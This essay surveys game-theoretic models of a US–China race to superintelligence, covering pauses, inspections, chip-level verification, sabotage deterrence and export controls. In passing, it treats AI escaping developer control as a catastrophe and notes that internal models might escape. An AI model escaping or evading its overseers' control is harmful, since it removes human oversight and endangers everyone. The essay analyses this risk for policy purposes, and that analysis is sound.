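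The author is also right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a country deciding whether to break a joint pause doesn't expect to lose. But the fear of losing raises the amount of trust it needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and *q* is 20%, the 44% above rises to 62%. So Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is a good reason to want strong inspections, even if it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

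One reader of the essay objected that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, which would make *W* enormous. If *D* were only twice *W*, the threshold would be 33%. The author replied that most decision-makers in government aren't thinking about life extension, though laboratory heads may be. The reader thought they would start to at about the time they took extinction seriously, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If that's right, greater awareness of superintelligence won't necessarily make leaders more cautious.

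A joint pause may not be worth zero either. If a country would have to go without cures and growth it expected, building becomes more attractive. When *D* is nine times *W*, a pause that brings a loss equal to half of *W* raises the threshold from 10% to 15%.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The basic models in both the RAND report and the essay treat the rivals as equals, but the rivals aren't equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues include a gap between the rivals and find four possible situations.

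In their model, a country that races accepts a 15% chance that its superintelligence will escape control if it wins. A country that pauses takes no such risk but moves more slowly. A safe win is worth 1, and a country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. Here *W* is now the *winner's advantage*, which ranges from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything. If a superintelligence escapes control, everyone loses *C*. The chance that the leader wins also depends on the size of its lead and on *σ*, a measure of uncertainty.

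Roussel and his colleagues call the four situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony:

- In *Preemption*, both countries race, because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, the countries are in a stag hunt.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses although it knows the laggard will race.
- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so bad that both countries pause without needing any assurance.

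The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with *σ* = 0.1. Each entry is a value of *C*, so 3.6 means that losing control would be 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

| Leader's lead (and its chance of winning if both do the same) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50%) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
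| 0.2 (88%) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 (95%) | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When the countries are level, trust matters over a wide range of costs. As the lead grows, this range shrinks and then disappears, because the leader becomes willing to pause regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing because a joint pause would preserve the leader's lead. If the lead is 0.2 and both countries pause, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning, and in a winner-takes-all race the loser gets nothing.

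Subversion is the closest any of these models comes to free-riding on a unilateral ban. With a lead of 0.2, a leader that pauses against a racing laggard still wins 62% of the time, but the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to just under 6%, because only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. If *C* is 2, the leader does better by pausing (worth about 0.51) than by racing (about 0.45), even though its rival takes advantage of the pause.

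This supports some restraint by a leader, but not a complete halt. A country that "pauses" in this model continues to develop AI with maximum safety, and can still win. A leader that had banned the work outright would not have the 62% chance of winning while the ban lasted. Roussel and his colleagues also make the generous assumption that pausing removes the danger entirely. They assume that the race ends when somebody wins, although they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence.

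Both countries are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard joins the pause if *C* is above 3.6 in a winner-takes-all race, but this threshold falls to 2.2 if *W* is 0.7. A leader that wants the laggard to pause too could therefore offer it a share of any later gains. Plan A's rewards for joining do something similar.

Greater uncertainty also helps. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, the laggard in the same example pauses when *C* is above 1.6. Cutting corners improves a country's chance of winning less when the result is harder to predict. In an even race, racing against a rival that pauses raises that chance from 50% to 82% when *σ* is 0.1, but only to 68% when it is 0.2. Somebody always wins in the formulas, so *σ* measures uncertainty about who will win, although Roussel and his colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence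 is possible. Armstrong and his colleagues likewise found the race safest when nobody knew their position in it.

That complicates verifying an agreement, because inspectors may reveal who is ahead as well as who is complying. Armstrong's team warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. On balance, inspections still seem worth having in a stag hunt, since a country has little reason to stop if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

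### Whether leaders see the same danger

In all these models, leaders' decisions depend on how dangerous they perceive AI to be. Roussel and his colleagues think perceptions are moving in the right direction. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. In November 2023, 28 countries also expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI by signing the Bletchley Declaration.

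This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the few people who would decide on a ban. Signing a declaration commits a government to very little. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the *New York Times* reported in September 2026. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. That would make leaders less likely to attack a rival's data centres, but also less likely to accept a ban. Rendall and his colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, part of the American case for racing assumes a race that China hasn't fully joined.

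Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has argued that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this doesn't give a city a reason to bring in the biggest horse. The comparison is a good response to the claim that a race must be rational because everyone is running. It doesn't show that advanced AI would harm those who build it, and the leaders would need to be persuaded of that.

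The rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that in RAND's example one country puts the harm from haste at 3 and the other puts it at 1, and each knows the other's view. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country knows this and does better to accelerate too, getting 3 instead of 0.6. One sceptical government is therefore enough to produce a race. Inspectors can't fix this, because the worried country is right to expect its rival to accelerate. To prevent the race, it would have to persuade the sceptic of the danger or change the payoffs, for example by offering to share the technology. Abraham and her colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

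Rivals can disagree about the gap as well. Rendall and his colleagues point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so they are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. In Roussel's model, if *C* is 3, the countries face a problem of trust when the lead is 0.1, but when it is 0.2, the leader should pause and the laggard should race. Estimates of the American lead vary so much that the two governments could easily disagree about which game they are playing.

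Even rivals who agree on everything can get stuck in a stag hunt's racing equilibrium, and the leading laboratories are already racing. When *c* is 3 in RAND's example, a country's payoff falls from 3 to 0.6 if it stops first. Its rival then gets 5.4 from racing but would get 6 by stopping too, so it should follow if it can see the ban and respond before the race is over. When *c* is 1, the rival would get 7.4 from racing and 6 from stopping, so it would keep racing. A unilateral ban could therefore lead to a joint one, but only if the rival shares the fear behind it and believes that the ban is real and will last.

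Evidence on how people behave in such a race is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play in pairs over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

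Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. The other player's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe choice by the other player nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

If governments behave like this, a rival may slow down more when it sees the leader slow down than when it is warned about the danger. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the results don't show how people treat a danger to everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han also found the effects of the rival's behaviour in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

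## Whether an agreement to hold back can last

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see each unsafe choice and respond to it in the next round. Governments and companies can often do the same, but RAND's single-round game and Roussel's model leave out this possibility. If rivals can respond, a country that would gain from cheating today may still keep to the agreement because it would lose more when the other side stops cooperating.

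### Punishing a cheat before the race is over

Two players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely can cooperate if both care enough about the future. Each holds back as long as the other does and defects forever after a single betrayal, a strategy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. This fails if the players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both defect. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

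Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and the game ends when it does. In the repeated version of their model, nobody knows in which round AGI will arrive, but it has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in each. Both countries start out cautious. If either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

A country that breaks the agreement is ahead for only one round, because its rival then speeds up too. In the single-round game, accelerating alone was worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the increase in the chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. Here the country gets that benefit only if AGI happens to arrive before the rival responds. But it has also started a permanent race, so the AGI that eventually arrives will be a hasty one, and the country bears the full cost *c*. Leaving aside any profits along the way, the agreement holds if

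*c* > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With the same numbers as before (*A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2), the right-hand side is 2.4*h*. A cost of 1, which was too small to prevent a race in the single-round game, is enough in the repeated game if *h* is below about 42%. If *h* is 10%, any cost above 0.24 is enough.

A round in this model represents the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to follow. Quicker detection therefore makes *h* smaller and the agreement stronger. The agreement weakens as AGI approaches, because a three-month delay matters much more when AGI may be six months away than when it is ten years away. Abraham and her colleagues keep *h* constant, but suggest letting it change over time as an extension.

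Profits earned before AGI arrives can also undo the agreement. If *h* is 10%, an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If each country earns just 0.1 more per round when both race than when both hold back, the cost of haste has to be above 1.14, instead of 0.24, for the agreement to last. Abraham and her colleagues conclude that a long wait favours cooperation if restraint pays better than racing in the meantime. Restraint might pay better if hasty products cause expensive accidents, but companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster presumably expect the opposite.

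The threat of punishment also works differently from nuclear deterrence, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A country considering a nuclear first strike has to fear retaliation. If retaliation would do it 100 units of harm and a strike has only a 10% chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, success has to be worth more than 900 units to justify the attack, even if the attack has no other downside. The paper assumes that a country with AGI under its control would dominate its rivals completely, so they could not strike back. That may be too strong, since the rivals' nuclear weapons might survive. But to the extent it's true, the other side has to detect and respond to a violation before the violator finishes building AGI.

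### When rivals can see each other slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each can see how capable the other's AI is. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable AI is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

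A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate *α* when it races. They shrink with its rival's capability, at a smaller rate *β*. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

The results are simplest if the risk of disaster is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so both prefer to race if the risk is lower than this. If its rival races regardless, a leader that slows to speed *g* gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the risk until the rival catches up. If the risk is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, whatever the rival does.

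To put invented numbers on this, let *α* be 20% a year, *β* be 15% and *g* be one half. The cutoffs are then an annual risk of 2.5% and 10%:

- Below 2.5%, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 2.5% and 10%, either can happen. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is set on racing.
- Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

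Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the upper part of the middle range, in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing. A leader that saw even a modest chance of a good response might therefore try it. With a lower risk of disaster, slowing down alone would be a worse bet.

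Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from one half to three quarters in the example above, both cutoffs fall by half, to 1.25% and 5%. The firms in the model can't speed up safety progress, but governments could pay for more research. An agreement can also come too late. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the firms keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

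All of this assumes that the firms can see each other's progress, but laboratories have internal models that the public doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while appearing to hold back. If safety advances at half of full speed, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, which it keeps even after the rival finds out and starts racing.

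The delay an agreement can survive depends heavily on the risk. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that pacing is sustainable with a delay of up to about 11 months if the annual risk is 3%, and up to 4.7 years if it is 5%. At 2.5%, pacing is not sustainable with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR follow a laboratory's internal work, which would shorten the delay. They assume that an internal model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If internal models can escape or speed up research, as seems likely, there is even more reason to let evaluators in early.

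A ban is more like a permanent stop than a change of speed, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each new advance might cause a disaster, but a firm that stops can keep selling what it has. As AI gets more dangerous, the firms reach a point where each would stop if it knew the other had. If they can see each other perfectly, both stop by that point. The first to stop can expect its rival to follow, because the rival sees it stop and no longer has a reason to continue.

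This is about the best case that theory offers for a unilateral ban, since one side's stop causes the other to stop. But the rival has to see the stop immediately, and both sides have to know that the other is rational and understands the danger. If the rival is slow to learn of the stop, there are also equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. The firms may also suspect each other of being a type that never stops. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

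Better detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each side loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. The temptation to wait can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, though even faster detection restores it. Two governments with mediocre intelligence about each other's AI could therefore both favour a halt and still each wait for the other to stop first.

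### The price of deterring a secret advance

Better detection costs money, and countries will pay for it only if the agreement is worth more to them than the inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out when that is the case. Gan's example gives each country 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for control over AI, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs for one country are then:

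| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. They create a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race. Under an agreement, they first choose a level of monitoring and pay for it. Each then decides whether to pause or cheat. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

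Complying is worth 2.5 to a country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected, a gain of 0.7, and 1.0 if it is caught, a loss of 1.5. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which equals 2.5 when *q* is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Above that, complying is the better choice, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most violations.

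However, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement relies on both governments weighing the odds as the game assumes, and a leader who was reckless or who underestimated the inspectors might not. A cautious government might therefore want a 90% chance of catching a cheat, which takes six times as much monitoring.

The amount of monitoring needed depends on the *response window*, the time a country has to discover a rival's secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive. If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of *m* per month and the window is *w* months long, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance with a 12-month window, *m* must be about 0.032, which means inspectors would need to find a secret programme within 31 months on average.

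Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement before monitoring. Monitoring reduces that gain by 27 for every unit of *m*, so each will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest window at which an agreement is possible, about 6.9 months. Even with a 12-month window, the most monitoring they would accept has only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. Reaching the cautious government's 90% would take 5.2 from each country, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

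### Why the time to respond runs out

In the example, the time the leader has to catch a secret programme by the follower (the response window) equals the time the follower needs to close the gap between them. This time starts at 12 months. Both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, so the gap stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster.

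| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops to 6.9 months. Neither country has cheated by then, and an observer who compared only their best models would see no change. By month 24, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough inspections.

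Several things can move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research is worth 7% of the leader's compute | 8.0 |
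| The follower's own research is worth 18% of the leader's compute | 2.5 |

Shared safety research helps an agreement last because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that matches the leader's safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe under a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% chance of catastrophe raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Countries then have less to gain by cheating and are willing to pay more for inspections, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

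Halving the cost of monitoring helps even more, reducing the necessary window to about 3.5 months. The example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so cheaper monitoring would sustain the agreement almost to its planned end.

The last two rows of the table are probably closer to reality than the first, since the ratio of China's compute to America's falls between theirs. If Chinese researchers use their chips about as well as American researchers do, the agreement would fail between month 2.5 and month 8 unless monitoring became cheaper. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example, and at the original price the two countries would never reach an agreement.

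A limit on new chips would help more directly. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. This supports Forethought's suggestion of freezing the supply of chips. It's a problem for Plan A, which calls for a five-year final pause but would keep adding data centres.

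The threat to restart also has to be credible. In the game, a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But Gan's simulation puts the risk of catastrophe in a full race at 80%, compared with 40% in the game. At that risk, the leader would do better to keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth little more than racing. When Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the agreement lasts until month 0.1.

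Fudenberg and Koh found that more danger makes restraint easier, but Gan's result is a reason not to rely on that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheat gets higher profits for a while. In Gan's, it can win control of AI, and the victim can respond only by making the world more dangerous, so fear of catastrophe discourages punishment as well as cheating.

The exact dates depend on invented payoffs and shouldn't guide a treaty. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though the leader in the simulation restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. A secret advance is therefore worth as much as the game assumes only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in war. The inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm, but real inspectors might, and a country that believed a false alarm could restart the race by mistake. The finding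 that the time to respond shrinks as long as countries keep adding chips seems robust.

### Inspecting chips or building in the limits

Countries could use AI chips to enforce an agreement. *Part III* of a series on hardware controls (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers fitting each chip with a tamper-resistant processor. In one kind of agreement, the processor only proves to other countries what the chip has been doing. In another, it also blocks forbidden computations, and countries can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the update.

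Built-in limits look safer because no government can abandon them overnight. But how tempting it is to defect depends on how much of an advantage the first defector gets. Aarne and Petrie give joint restraint a value of 1, winning the race a value of *U*, and both losing and catastrophe a value of 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first defector otherwise wins with probability *v*, defecting doesn't pay as long as

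*U*(1 − *d*)*v* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *v*, the first defector's chance of winning, is below 74%.

If an agreement relies only on verification, a country that discovers cheating can immediately lift its own restrictions, so *v* stays close to 50%. But the agreement may collapse very suddenly, because both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start using them the same day for the most dangerous kinds of training.

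With built-in limits, a country has to bypass the locks on its chips before it can cheat, which is difficult. But if it secretly finds a flaw that works on many chips at once, it can free its own chips while its rival's stay locked. It could even refuse to sign the update that would unlock the rival's chips. The cheat then has longer to build a lead, so *v* is higher, and the fear of being left with locked chips might keep countries from signing the agreement at all.

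Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, except in a world where a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, which they don't find plausible at present. Their reasoning is convincing if inspectors detect cheating quickly. If a secret programme could run undetected for months, as in Gan's example, verification would lose much of its advantage, because the cheat would get a long head start under either kind of agreement.

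The 74% threshold also falls as winning becomes more valuable, to 56% if winning is worth 2 and to 37% if it is worth 3. At 37%, a country would leave the agreement even for an evenly matched race. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it would be, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed.

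A country that is already ahead is also harder to bring into an agreement. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race, and winning is worth 1.5, it is better off joining only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Below that, the follower would have to offer concessions to make joining worthwhile.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In all these models, the punishment for cheating is a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that countries could threaten to disable the offending project instead. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Any state that aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI would face preventive sabotage. This could involve covert action or open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

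*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the impulse to stop a rival's AI project will exist whether or not anyone plans for it, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The paper proposes channeling this impulse into a stable form of deterrence, so that the threat alone prevents the project.

A threat of sabotage might be credible where a threat to restart development isn't. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, a country won't restart because a second programme would make catastrophe more likely, but sabotage would stop the first programme without starting another. Sabotage would also give a country that had banned advanced AI some way to respond to a rival that continued. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that this kind of deterrence slows development on both sides, which a race would speed up.

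The main objection is that a country can't punish a violation it can't see or define. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the red lines for AI development as unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. As with Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, governments could disagree about whether a project had become dangerous. A country might attack a harmless project if it set its red line too low, or act too late if it set the line too high.

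Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack, and that the victim may be unable to retaliate. Deterrence works best when both sides know what will happen if they cross a line. Here they might not know where the line is, whether the other side has noticed a crossing, or how much damage sabotage would do.

Inspections could partly answer this objection by giving both countries the same facts and an agreed definition of a violation. Sabotage then seems more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. It would still be dangerous, because the target might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war.

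The threat of sabotage may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware, together with methods for training AI across many sites, will eventually let developers build the most advanced AI without large data centres. A saboteur would then have no obvious target. Even before then, AI could make it easier to guard a project against spies and hackers. If it did, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a country that wanted to enforce the red line would have to risk nuclear war.

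## How far control of advanced chips makes a ban enforceable

The United States already refuses to sell advanced chips to China, which is a much less dangerous way to hold back a rival than attacking its data centres. This helps more with a ban meant to slow a rival's progress than with one meant to stop it, because the rival can still use the chips it already has.

### From design to data centre

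Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide more than half of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest comes from chips designed by other American companies, mainly Google, Amazon and AMD. None of the four owns a factory that can make these chips.

Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, can print patterns nearly as fine by going over each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

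TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the processors. Each needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Server makers then build the finished chips into racks for data centres.

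China has companies at every stage of chip production but is weak at the hardest ones. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't name the source.

| Stage | Who controls it | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (United States) | About 15 AI chip companies, led by Huawei |
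| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of EUV machines | Imported DUV machines, but no EUV |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the most advanced processors | SMIC, which makes less advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), with nearly all of it | No volume production |
| Packaging | TSMC, with most AI chips | Smaller domestic firms |
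| Data centres | The United States, with roughly seven times China's compute | Plenty of electricity but too few chips |

### Who can deny chips to whom

A stage that so few firms or countries control is a chokepoint. The United States makes few of the most advanced chips, but it has power over foreign factories because they depend on American software, tools and parts. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over many foreign-made chips that rely on this technology. It can therefore forbid TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei.

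The United States still needs its allies to control chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes remaining loopholes in the sale and servicing of DUV machines. Servicing matters because a factory's existing machines gradually stop working without spare parts and engineers.

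A country outside this supply chain can't enforce its ban abroad in the same way. If Kenya banned superintelligence, it could close data centres in Kenya and refuse to buy foreign AI, but Nvidia and TSMC could keep supplying everyone else without its permission. Some smaller states, such as the Netherlands, have more influence because they sit at chokepoints in the chain.

A firm that stops developing advanced AI has even less power over its rivals, and it may help them, because chips are scarce and competitors can buy the ones it no longer wants. Similarly, if the United States banned the training of frontier models, American companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to seek permission to sell the surplus to China. A country that bans AI development unilaterally therefore needs export controls even more than one that is racing to develop it.

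### What American rules allowed in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell some high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The following month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, stopped refusing licences by default for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. It now decides case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

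Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions exporters have to meet, including independent testing in the United States, checks on customers, and a certificate that America has enough chips for itself. A domestic ban on AI training would make that last condition easier to meet, so the rule could let more chips go to China while American training is stopped.

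Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked the US government for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and it approved 879,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approved total doesn't measure deliveries, since the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

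Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, which gave him a reason to play the trade down. His statement is still plausible, because Beijing was reportedly limiting purchases too.

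Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Guidance from May, described in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries needed licences to receive advanced chips, but it did not stop this remote use.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres already providing such compute have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". America relies on this threat because it can't easily remove chips already installed in countries such as Malaysia.

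The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The limit on rented compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so one data centre or linked group can have around 760 of them. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about five and a half weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training. The limit may slow Chinese laboratories considerably, but it is much too loose to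 enforce a ban like MIRI's.

### What China makes, smuggles and rents

Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans that found Huawei would make only 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. The 2027 figure may also be out of date, because in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). But Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, which is credible because the company has an interest in looking strong.

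Huawei also says it sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is compatible with the 4% estimate, since Nvidia can legally sell very little there. Analysts forecast that Chinese chips will supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but market share doesn't show how many chips China will have.

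SMIC's manufacturing capacity limits the combined output of Chinese chip companies. Huawei has 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and its competitor Cambricon has 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. If Huawei's share yields 4% of Nvidia's compute, all of SMIC's advanced capacity would yield about 9%. The figure could be somewhat higher if Huawei uses part of its share for phones, or lower if memory runs short.

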